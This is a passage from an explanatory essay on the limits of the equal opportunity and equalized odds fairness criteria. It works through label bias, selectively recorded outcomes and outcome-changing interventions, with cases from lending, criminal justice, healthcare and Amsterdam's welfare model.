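Hardt and colleagues themselves proved in 2016 that equal opportunity disregards how group differences arise, an objection researchers were still raising in 2026. They also briefly mentioned biased outcomes, but they were less alert to some problems with comparing error rates at all.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that requiring equal error rates has serious statistical limitations. Baer and colleagues endorse their argument about one of these, infra-marginality. An error rate is an average over everyone on one side of a cut-off, including people far from it, so it depends on how risk varies within each group as well as on the standard the lender applies. In the wealth scenario, the lender requires the same chance of repayment from everybody, but the two groups' true positive rates are 97.7% and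 50%. Hardt and colleagues did not treat this problem as a reason to doubt the criterion.

Baer and colleagues also dispute a main argument for equalized odds, that a perfect predictor always satisfies it. If repayment depends partly on chance, no predictor can always be right. The best possible score gives each applicant's exact probability of repaying, and such a score will generally violate equalized odds, as it does in the two scenarios. This objection is strong because lenders have to choose among imperfect scores, and knowing that a perfect one would pass gives them little guidance.

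A predictor can fail equal opportunity by using a covariate that helps to cause the outcome, even if that covariate is unrelated to race. Suppose a lender sets interest rates without regard to race, so that half of each group gets a low rate, and that low rates make repayment easier. In group 0, 90% of borrowers repay at the low rate and 80% at the high rate. In group 1, the figures are 60% and 30%. A predictor that accepts everyone with a low rate accepts half of each group, but it fails equal opportunity because its true positive rate is 53% in group 0 and 67% in group 1. The rates differ because a larger share of group 1's repayers needed the low rate in order to repay.

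Baer and colleagues think covariates usually come before the outcome and help to cause it. They consider it rare for a covariate to be a consequence of the outcome, as in the ancestry scenario. That seems right for lending, because a financial record on file today cannot result from a repayment next year. It is less convincing for medical diagnosis, where a predictor uses symptoms to detect a disease the patient already has.

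They suggest an alternative requirement, that people with the same true probability of a good outcome receive the same distribution of predictions in every group. This handles the wealth scenario well, because the lender can use wealth without adjusting for group membership. But the best score also satisfies the requirement in the ancestry scenario, where two applicants with identical financial records get different decisions because of their ancestry.

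## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

The lender in the running example passes an equal opportunity audit because, in each group, it approves 80% of the people recorded as repaying. That result means little if the records are wrong. Records have label bias when they are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another.

Some labels are human judgements. Varley and Belle (2019), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models*, argue that if people assigned the labels, their prejudice may explain a group's lower rate of good outcomes, and a predictor that satisfies equal opportunity will perpetuate that prejudice. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, give the example of redlining, in which US lenders refused loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters.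 A model trained on those labels would predict default for Black applicants who would have repaid.

Other labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) defines label bias as the use of a biased proxy in place of the outcome that a model should ideally predict. Examples include using arrests to measure offending and medical bills to measure illness.

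### How mislabelling hides a gap

Suppose a debt collector is too quick to record defaults in group 1, and 200 of the 600 people recorded as defaulters there actually repaid. Group 1 then has 600 real repayers, as many as group 0, but only 400 of them are recorded as repayers. The lender approves 60 of the recorded defaulters in group 1. Suppose 20 of them are mislabelled repayers.

| Group 1 | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
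|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers recorded as repaying | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Repayers recorded as defaulting | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All real repayers | 600 | 340 | 57% |
| Real defaulters | 400 | 40 | 10% |

In group 0, where the records are right, 80% of repayers get a loan. The real gap is therefore 23 percentage points, but an auditor who uses the records finds no gap. The lender also appears to satisfy equalized odds, because it approves 10% of recorded defaulters in each group.

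The real rate in group 1 is a weighted average:

real rate = (1 − q) × recorded rate + q × approval rate among the mislabelled

Here q is the share of the group's real repayers who are recorded as defaulters. In the example q is one third, so the real rate is two thirds of 80% plus one third of 10%, or 57%.

An auditor can calculate only the recorded rate. Someone who also knew q could narrow the real rate to between 53% and 63%. The lender approves only 60 recorded defaulters in group 1, so it approves at most 60 of the 200 mislabelled repayers. If q could be anything, the range is 34% to 83%.

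The result is different if the mislabelling is unrelated to the lender's decisions. The lender then approves 160 of the 200 mislabelled repayers, the same proportion as for other repayers, so the real rate is 80%, which matches the recorded rate. An audit can therefore be right even when a third of a group's repayers are mislabelled, provided the lender approves them as often as the rest.

We have reason to expect that they often won't. If the collector is harshest in certain postcodes, a predictor trained on the collector's records will learn to give low scores to people in those postcodes. The mislabelled repayers live there too, so the lender will refuse them more often than other repayers. In the extreme case, a perfect predictor of the recorded outcome refuses all of them, and its real rate is 1 − q. That is 67% in group 1 and 100% in group 0, although the predictor passes every error-rate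 test on the records.

### How equal opportunity can correct biased labels

The strongest result in the criterion's favour assumes that labels are wrong at random. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a lender can train a predictor on biased labels, require equal opportunity on those same labels, and get the predictor that is most accurate about the true outcomes. The lender doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong.

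The analysis assumes that the best predictor accepts the same share of each group and that every applicant has the same chance, η, of turning out differently from its prediction, so the two groups actually repay at the same rate. All labels in group 0 are correct. In group 1, each repayer has the same chance, ν, of being recorded as a defaulter, and no defaulter is recorded as a repayer. The lender is also assumed to have unlimited data.

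Suppose each group has 900 applicants, whom the covariates divide into 600 safe applicants and 300 risky ones. Of the safe applicants, 80% repay, and of the risky ones, 20% do. The best predictor approves the safe applicants and refuses the risky ones. It approves 480 of the 540 repayers in each group, or 89%.

Now suppose the records wrongly list half the repayers in group 1 as defaulters. Of the 600 safe applicants in that group, 240 have a recorded repayment and 360 a recorded default. A learning algorithm that minimizes errors measured against these records will refuse everyone in group 1, because even the safe applicants appear more likely to default than to repay.

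Equal opportunity prevents this because refusing everyone in group 1 makes its true positive rate zero, so the lender would have to refuse everyone in group 0 as well. That would avoid 120 recorded mistakes among the safe applicants in group 1 but add 360 in group 0. The best predictor still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records. Group 1 has 270 recorded repayers, 240 safe and 30 risky, and approving the 240 safe ones gives a true positive rate of 89%, as before. The best predictor therefore has the fewest recorded mistakes of any predictor that meets the constraint.

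For mislabelling alone, Blum and Stangl's condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is group 1's share of all applicants. The first term reflects the mistakes that refusing everyone would add in group 0. The second does the same for group 1 and is negative when most safe applicants there have a default on record. (A further condition, which rules out approving everyone, always holds if mislabelling is the only problem.) In the example, where the groups are the same size, the best predictor survives until three quarters of group 1's repayers are mislabelled. If group 1 makes up a third of applicants or less and η is below 25%, the method works however many of its repayers are mislabelled, short of all of them.

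Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relaxed some of the assumptions, so that the chance of error may vary between applicants, up to a limit, if the groups still repay equally often. If the predictor may leave uncertain cases undecided, a similar result holds for any population in which the best such predictor satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides.

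A lender that enforced equalized odds on the records would have to reject the best predictor. In group 0, that predictor approves 120 of the 360 defaulters, or 33%. In group 1, it approves 360 of the 630 recorded defaulters, or 57%, because 240 of those 360 are repayers with the wrong label. In the debt collector example, passing equalized odds was a bad sign for the same reason. To treat mislabelled repayers like other repayers, the lender would have had to approve 160 of them, but it approved only 60 recorded defaulters in total.

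Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity fails too, but their counterexample removes repayers from the data instead of mislabelling them. If half of group 1's repayers are missing, the best predictor approves 57% of that group's remaining applicants and 67% of group 0's, which violates demographic parity. If the repayers are only mislabelled, it approves 600 of 900 in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity whatever the labels are. In that case, Sharma and Deshpande's condition for demographic parity is the same as the one for equal opportunity. Of the three criteria, only equal opportunity works for both missing and mislabelled repayers.

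### When the correction fails

The proof depends on group 1's repayers being mislabelled at random. Suppose instead that all 270 mislabelled repayers are safe applicants. The records then contain 210 safe repayers and 60 risky ones, and the best predictor's recorded true positive rate in group 1 falls from 89% to 78%. The best predictor no longer satisfies equal opportunity on the records, so a lender who enforces the criterion has to abandon that predictor.

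The groups must also have the same true repayment rate. If group 1 had 450 safe applicants and 450 risky ones, the best predictor would approve 360 of its 450 repayers, or 80%, compared with 89% in group 0. That predictor would violate equal opportunity even with perfect records, so a lender that imposed the criterion could never recover it. Blum and Stangl concede that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they cite evidence that, for some alleged crimes, different groups offend at similar rates but have very different arrest rates.

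Errors in the other direction, where bad outcomes are recorded as good ones, also cause trouble. Sharma and Deshpande show that the recorded true positive rate then becomes a weighted average of the real true positive and false positive rates. Suppose a lender approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups. If one in ten recorded repayers in group 1 actually defaulted, and the errors are random, the recorded true positive rate for that group is 73%. If group 2's records are accurate, its rate is 80%, so the lender appears to discriminate when it doesn't.

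Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that such simple models cannot accurately represent historical bias, which results from complex interactions over time. Blum and Stangl's theorem shows that a fairness constraint can increase real accuracy, but a lender relying on it needs to know that the mislabelling is random and that the groups really repay equally often. The lender cannot establish either from biased records.

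### Arrests in place of offences

*Counterfactual Fairness* gives the example of a city that decides where to send police by estimating crime in each neighbourhood. The city's analyst combines a register of residents with arrest records. Because of historical segregation, people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, and some neighbourhoods have more police, who make more arrests. A resident with no arrest may have committed a crime without being caught. Kusner and colleagues conclude that enforcing equal opportunity on these records will not remedy the unfairness, and propose modelling the differences in enforcement instead.

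Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 200 commit an offence. Police catch 100 of them in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 40 in the other, so the first appears from arrest records to have two and a half times as much crime. If the good outcome is having no arrest, an equal opportunity test compares 900 people in the first neighbourhood with 960 in the second. The test counts all of them as law-abiding, including 100 uncaught offenders in the first and 160 in the second.

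The COMPAS dispute has the same weakness. ProPublica and the score's maker disagreed about which rates to compare, but both measured reoffending by rearrest. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the evidence on how arrests differ from offending. The limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. Unequal enforcement matters more for lesser offences, which account for most arrests, and the evidence is strongest for drug crimes. Surveys suggest that white people in the US are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

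Fogliato and colleagues asked how many "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without getting caught, would be enough to change an audit's conclusion. To keep the main analysis simple, they assumed that no arrest was false and that only white defendants included hidden recidivists. They describe both assumptions as implausible and show in a supplement how to drop the second.

Among white defendants with no recorded rearrest, 23% had a high-risk COMPAS score. Suppose that white and Black defendants actually reoffended equally often. Then 12% of white defendants would have reoffended without a recorded rearrest. Equal opportunity concerns the racial gap in high-risk scores among people who did not reoffend. That gap would be smaller than ProPublica measured only if fewer than 23% of these hidden reoffenders had high-risk scores. It seems unlikely that people who did reoffend would have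 high-risk scores less often than white defendants with no recorded rearrest.

ProPublica also found that, among people who did reoffend, white people were more likely than Black people to have a low-risk score. This gap would shrink only if more than 52% of the hidden reoffenders had high-risk scores. The two gaps can't both shrink, so at least one must be larger than ProPublica measured. Fogliato and colleagues' analysis implies that the disparities could be worse if reoffending were equal, which weakens the common interpretation that the unequal error rates are a by-product of unequal reoffending.

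The evidence in COMPAS's favour is also fragile. With rearrest as the outcome, the score passes a standard test of calibration by race. It would fail if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 were hidden reoffenders, meaning that they reoffended but were not rearrested. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, 30 would be enough. Using a different test, Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and that at 7% it might fail however their scores were distributed.

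The same method can also show that a score that seems biased might not be. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006, and found that it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. But the score could still be calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders in their test data had reoffended without getting caught. That would mean police had missed only 6.9% of the white reoffenders.

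Most of these are worst cases, since Fogliato and colleagues looked for the arrangement of hidden reoffenders that would change the result most. Nobody knows whether 20 uncaught reoffenders had a score of 8. Still, people who rely on these audits are assuming that a small number of particular errors did not occur, and they can't check this with arrest data.

### Health costs in place of need

The best-known case outside criminal justice is a widely used algorithm that selects patients with complex health needs for programmes offering extra help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied it in 2019. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains that the algorithm predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their needs. Sicker patients generally cost more, but spending also depends on access to care. Black patients had less access and therefore lower costs,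 so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than their health warranted.

An audit that used the recorded outcome would have missed this. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), costs were equally predictable for Black and white patients. The mislabelled patients were those with serious needs and low bills. The algorithm predicted bills well, so it gave these patients low scores, and predicting costs more accurately would only have made those low scores more consistent.

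Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate assumes the disparity is removed entirely, so it overstates what a new target alone would achieve. They also developed a corrected algorithm, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes as much fairer and more accurate. The same paper notes that the original findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

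The 2025 study tested whether a hospital could discover such a problem before using a model. In a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, it compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as possible targets. The sample was only 3% of the available data, but the researchers report that it was enough to identify the least biased target.

A count of chronic conditions reflects need more closely than a bill does, but it doesn't fully remove the original problem, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists underdiagnosis, caused by poor care and barriers to access, among the sources of label bias in medical data.

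### Experiments that add label bias

Researchers seldom know which labels in real data are wrong, so Ceccon and colleagues introduced errors themselves. In seven standard datasets, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, then trained ordinary models with no fairness constraint. They left the test labels unchanged so that they could compare the models' decisions with the original outcomes. The table gives the difference between the groups' true positive rates, in percentage points, for four of the datasets.

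| Data and protected attribute | No labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | 100% changed | How well covariates reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS (rearrest), race | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |

In the last column, 0.5 would mean that the covariates give no information about a person's group, and 1 that they identify it perfectly. Label bias did much more damage where the covariates revealed the group. If a model can distinguish women from men, it learns to predict fewer good outcomes only for women. Otherwise, it predicts fewer good outcomes for everybody, which keeps the gap small but harms people in both groups. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing covariates, label bias had less effect on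 the gap.

Another experiment left the disadvantaged group out of the training data. In six of eight comparisons with 20% of the group's positive labels changed, the gap was smaller when the group was left out than when it was included, although most of the differences were too small or variable to be conclusive. Adding people from a disadvantaged group to a dataset may therefore do little to help them if their labels are biased.

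The original labels may be wrong, however. The COMPAS labels, for example, are rearrests, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding bias to any already present. The label changes were also random within the group, as in Blum and Stangl's model, so an auditor using equally biased test labels would have found roughly the same gaps, except where no positive labels remained to check.

Systematic errors are harder to detect. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied models that outline an object in an image. They used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines in the training labels for some of the women. They measured how closely the models' outlines matched both the biased labels and the correct ones. When they raised the share of women with shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women fell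 from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the biased labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct ones. An auditor with only the biased labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer.

Parikh and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for violating equalized odds on the biased labels. When half the women's outlines were altered, the real gap was 5.7 points with the penalty and 5.5 without it. On images of skin lesions, the penalty narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 to 13.9 points but made the outlines slightly less accurate overall. These results suggest that enforcing a fairness criterion on biased labels can help, though not reliably.

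### Looking for bias without correct labels

Several recent methods try to find label bias using only the biased data. Parikh and colleagues train a model on part of the data and look for places in the rest where its confident predictions differ from the labels. In the photographs of faces, the rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% when no outlines were altered to 15.0% when half were, while the rate for men stayed at about 3%. The method also correctly showed that the women's outlines were too small.

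Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, look for wrong labels by estimating how much each training example affects a model's predictions, since a wrongly labelled example tends to have an unusually large effect. They tested this by changing 20% of the labels in one class of a dataset. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found nearly 90% of the wrong labels. The method worked less well on chest X-rays, but mislabelled images still consistently had higher influence scores.

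Ceccon and colleagues instead look at how well a model separates good outcomes from bad ones in each group, assuming that biased labels make the disadvantaged group's outcomes harder to separate. In almost every dataset, their measure rose as they changed more labels, but the rise was barely noticeable in COMPAS.

All three methods depend on wrong labels standing out from the rest of the data. When Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines of all the women's faces, the signal weakened because the model had learned the shrunken outlines as correct. Something similar could happen if police enforced the law differently against an entire group, because a model would have few correctly labelled people in that group to learn from.

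The methods can also raise false alarms. In the images of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before Parikh and colleagues added any errors. The difference could come from biased labels or from lesions being harder to outline on darker skin. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data in which the groups differ.

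Fogliato and colleagues suggest using surveys of self-reported offences and research on wrongful arrests and convictions to estimate whose records are likely to be wrong.

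## When the people earlier decisions excluded are missing from the data

Even a lender whose records contain no mistakes has no repayment record for the people it turned away. Similarly, police learn whether someone is carrying a weapon only if they search that person. Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are recorded only when an earlier decision went a certain way. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that this makes it difficult to evaluate a new way of making decisions, because the data come from the old way.

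Missing outcomes affect equal opportunity because its true positive rate is the share approved among everyone who would repay, including people who never got a loan. Demographic parity compares only approval rates, so missing outcomes don't affect it.

### How missing applicants hide a gap

The crudest mistake is to test a lender only on its own borrowers. All of them got loans, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group and the lender passes automatically. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated learning algorithms that rely on this test. Three algorithms were supposed to keep the gap in true positive rates below 5 percentage points but measured it only among accepted applicants. They produced average gaps of 30 to 41 points, while an algorithm with no fairness goal produced a gap of 38.

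A more careful lender tests its new predictor on people whom an earlier loan officer approved. A predictor can fail this test, but it can also pass when it should fail. In the running example, the lender's most profitable cut-off was 650 in both groups, and at that cut-off 70% of repayers in group 0 and 50% in group 1 got loans. Suppose the earlier officer approved everyone in group 0 but only those in group 1 who scored at least 600.

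| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers among all applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Repayers on record | 600 | 280 |
| Repayers scoring 650 or more | 420 | 200 |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 70% | 50% |
| True positive rate on record | 70% | 71% |

The officer turned away 120 applicants in group 1 who scored below 600 but would have repaid. The new cut-off would exclude all of them too, but an auditor does not count these refusals because the applicants are missing from the records. The lender therefore appears to satisfy equal opportunity already and has no reason to lower group 1's cut-off.

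### Why harsh screening carries over

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, analysed this problem in general. They distinguish the training population, whose outcomes are on record, from the target population, to whom the lender will apply the predictor. For either population, they define the inequity of opportunity as the difference between two groups' true positive rates:

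P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

A positive value means group 1 is worse off. In the example, it is about −1 percentage point in the training population and 20 points in the target population. Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for the inequity that remains in the target population after a lender equalizes the rates in the training population.

Which group this harms depends on how strictly the earlier loan officer screened each one. If the officer screened a group strictly, the repayers on record mostly have high scores. If the lender then sets a cut-off that 80% of them clear, fewer than 80% of everyone in the group who would repay will get a loan. When the officer screened leniently, the repayers on record resemble the rest, and the rate stays close to 80%. The group that was screened more strictly is therefore worse off again, even though the lender adjusted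 its predictor to treat the groups equally.

Kallus and Zhou first prove this for a case in which screening raised the scores of recorded repayers in one group and lowered them or left them unchanged in the other. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for most lenders, who prefer high scores in every group. Their more realistic result allows screening to raise the scores of recorded repayers in both groups. One group is then worse off at any cut-offs within the range where its true positive rate falls further than the other's between the training and target populations.

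They illustrate this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half in each group. On average, applicants in group 0 have more bank accounts, which raise the chance of repayment, and those in group 1 have more missed payments, which lower it. If the lender equalizes the groups' true positive rates in the recorded data at any level between 58% and 95%, group 1 is worse off in the target population.

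The simulated past lender used the same rule for both groups, approving each applicant with a probability equal to that person's chance of repaying. This meant approving about two thirds of group 0 and one third of group 1. The effect can therefore arise from a uniform rule that excludes more repayers in one group than in the other, even if no loan officer holds either group to a higher standard.

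A small change in the past rule can also reverse which group is disadvantaged. Kallus and Zhou compared credit card holders above and below the median age of about 32. When they deleted the records of the 10% with the lowest incomes, predictors adjusted on the remaining records disadvantaged younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they instead deleted the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the predictors disadvantaged older people. An auditor who knows only that earlier decisions excluded some people can't tell which group the test will favour.

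Past discrimination does not bias the test if selection depended on group membership alone. If the officer had refused nine in ten members of group 1 by lottery, the remaining repayers would be a random sample of the group's repayers, so their true positive rate would be right apart from sampling error. Kallus and Zhou prove that residual unfairness disappears under this condition, but they consider such cases rare.

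### The stop-and-frisk study

They also studied New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, which let police stop, question and sometimes search people in the street on reasonable suspicion. Police stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of stops produced no evidence of a crime. The records cover only the people police stopped.

Kallus and Zhou used these records to train a model that predicts whether a search for a weapon would find nothing. They imagined police using the model to choose whom to stop and search. Here the good outcome is being innocent, and people are "accepted" when police leave them alone. Equal opportunity therefore requires police to stop and search the same share of innocent people in every racial group.

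The table shows the share of innocent people the model would target, first among people in the stop records and then, by Kallus and Zhou's estimate, in the city's population.

| | Equal opportunity: stop records | Equal opportunity: city | Equalized odds: stop records | Equalized odds: city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
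| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

Equalized odds raises the estimated share of people wrongly targeted in every group, though it narrows the range across groups from nine points to seven. The model would also miss people carrying weapons at unequal rates in the city, an estimated 22% of white carriers and 12% of white Hispanic carriers, even though it misses 20% of carriers in every group in the stop records.

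The city estimates depend on strong assumptions. Kallus and Zhou had no search data for people whom police never stopped, so they adjusted the stop records to match the city's mix of race and police precinct in a 2010 census survey. They assumed that, within each precinct and race, stopped people resembled other residents in every other covariate. Those covariates include the officer's reasons for suspicion, and people whom officers never stopped probably gave them less reason for suspicion than people they did stop. They also assumed that two people with the same covariates were equally likely to be carrying a weapon whether or not police had stopped them. The figures are better evidence that rates can diverge when the population changes than of how many innocent New Yorkers the model would target.

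### Reweighting the records

The adjustment they used is a standard remedy for unrepresentative samples. The analyst counts each recorded person more or less heavily, so that the records resemble the target population. The weight for someone with covariates X in group A is

P(in the target population | X, A) / P(in the training population | X, A)

When a lender's target population is everyone who applies, the numerator is 1, so the weight is one divided by the applicant's chance of past approval.

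Suppose the loan officer had approved everyone in group 1 who scored above 600 and a random quarter of those who scored below. The records would then contain 310 repayers from group 1, made up of the 280 above 600 and 30 of the 120 below. The cut-off of 650 accepts 200 of these 310, or 65%. If the analyst counts each of the 30 four times, the total becomes 400 and the rate becomes 50%, which is correct. The lender can then choose cut-offs that equalize the weighted rates between groups.

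To calculate these weights, the lender needs the files of both approved and rejected applicants, but not the rejected applicants' outcomes. Police stop records don't include people whom officers didn't stop, so the analyst needs a separate source, such as a census, that describes the target population using the same variables. Every kind of applicant must also have had some chance of approval. In the original version of the example, the officer refused everyone in group 1 who scored below 600, so there are no approved applicants of that kind to weight.

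Valdrighi and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that predicts the missing outcomes and approves more applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, to learn about them. In their lending simulation, it reduced the gap to 3 percentage points but earned about 61% less than the algorithm with no fairness goal. A real lender would make some of those extra loans to people who then default.

### When past decisions used unrecorded information

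Reweighting also assumes that approved and rejected applicants with the same covariates are equally likely to repay. That is reasonable if the officer saw only what is on file. But suppose the officer interviewed everyone in group 1 who scored below 600 and approved the quarter who made the best impression. If the officer is a good judge, that quarter might include 60 repayers instead of 30. Counting each of them four times gives 240 repayers below 600, twice the true number, and the estimated true positive rate falls to 38%. A lender that relied on this estimate would lower group 1's cut-off too far.

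Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that unrecorded information can even make a predictor favour the group that earlier decision makers discriminated against. A loan officer who is biased against a group approves its members only if they make an exceptional impression, which their files don't record. Those borrowers then repay more often than their files would suggest, so a predictor trained on them overestimates how likely the group's members are to repay, and this effect grows with the officer's bias.

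Rambachan and Roth showed this with New York's stop-and-frisk data. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the predictor and simulated different degrees of bias by deleting the results of some searches. As the simulated police became more biased against Black people, the predictor placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Kallus and Zhou, by contrast, had given their model those reasons as covariates.

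The studies don't contradict each other, because Rambachan and Roth examined predictors with no fairness adjustment and did not compare true positive rates. The reversal also depends on how the lender trains the predictor. If the lender trains it to imitate the officer's decisions, or records every rejected applicant as a defaulter, the predictor reproduces the officer's bias. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that past discrimination always biases a predictor in the same direction.

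Random assignment of cases sometimes makes it possible to estimate the missing outcomes. New York City assigns bail judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and the data record how those people behave after release. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extrapolated from these differences between judges and found that both a sophisticated machine learning model and a simpler regression discriminated against Black defendants, although neither was trained on race. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the same differences to build predictors that removed this discrimination and were also more accurate.

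Few lenders assign applicants to loan officers at random. Without random assignment or a similar source of evidence, an analyst may be able to establish only a range for the true gap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what analysts can learn about accuracy and fairness from selectively recorded outcomes.

### When the decision changes the outcome

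In other cases everyone has a recorded outcome, but an earlier decision changed it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of teachers who use a model to predict which pupils will fail an exam, so they can offer them tutoring. Everyone who gets tutoring passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend.

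Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without tutoring, and the model correctly flags all 80. Only the flagged boys get tutoring, and they all pass, while the flagged girls fail. Among pupils who passed, the model flagged 40 of 100 boys and none of the 60 girls, so it violates equal opportunity and appears biased against boys. Yet it made no mistakes about who needed help. If the school corrected the apparent bias by flagging fewer boys, some boys who needed tutoring would not get it.

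Coston and colleagues propose defining error rates by the outcome each person would have had without the intervention. They prove that equalizing observed error rates equalizes these counterfactual rates only under a condition unlikely to hold in practice.

They then tested an equalized-odds adjustment on simulated data. Two groups had the same risk of a bad outcome without treatment, and treatment cut that risk by 90% in both, but 71% of one group received it, compared with 40% of the other. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment, the original risk scores averaged 0.50 in both groups. After the adjustment, they averaged 0.42 in the group treated more often and 0.36 in the other. The adjustment therefore made people who needed help harder to identify, especially in the group that was already getting less of it. Equal opportunity concerns people who would have been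 fine without treatment. Among them, the adjustment opened a smaller gap, with average scores of 0.30 and 0.34.

In real data, the same mistake can make a model miss people who need help. Coston and colleagues studied more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and an investigation can prevent further harm. A model trained on what happened afterwards rated some dangerous cases low-risk because investigators had made them safer. If staff had used it to choose half the calls for investigation, it would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed a child from home. A model that predicted the risk without an investigation would have selected 73% of those cases.

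Estimating what would have happened without an investigation requires an assumption similar to the one behind reweighting, namely that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the risk to the child. Coston and colleagues think this may be reasonable for the hotline, since the data contain most of what the call screeners use, but they cannot test it.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

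Smart Check, a model Amsterdam wanted to use to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, behaved very differently in a test and in use. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. These were a highly selective sample. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries.

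The city tried to equalize the share of everyone in each group who was wrongly flagged, which is a different criterion from equal opportunity. It could calculate this share by investigating only the people the model flagged. For equal opportunity, it would also have needed to know how many of the remaining applications were correct. Figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model show that it also violated equal opportunity. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, the model flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of those with it.

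When the city tested the original model on applications from 2021 and 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. In response, the city reweighted the training cases. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled "investigation worthy" and more to Western applicants with that label, and did the reverse for applicants without it. These weights were not meant to make the training cases resemble the people who apply, as Kallus and Zhou's are. In a new test, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

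The original model had been biased against non-Dutch applicants and men. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. On these applications, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended.

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low for a population with far fewer suspicious applications than the training data. That would explain why there were too many flags, but not which groups received them. The labels were also partly subjective, so people missing from the data may not have been the only problem. The city ended the pilot in November 2023 and went back to relying on caseworkers. According to the city's tests, caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and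 Dutch nationals more often.

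## When accurate records carry inherited disadvantage

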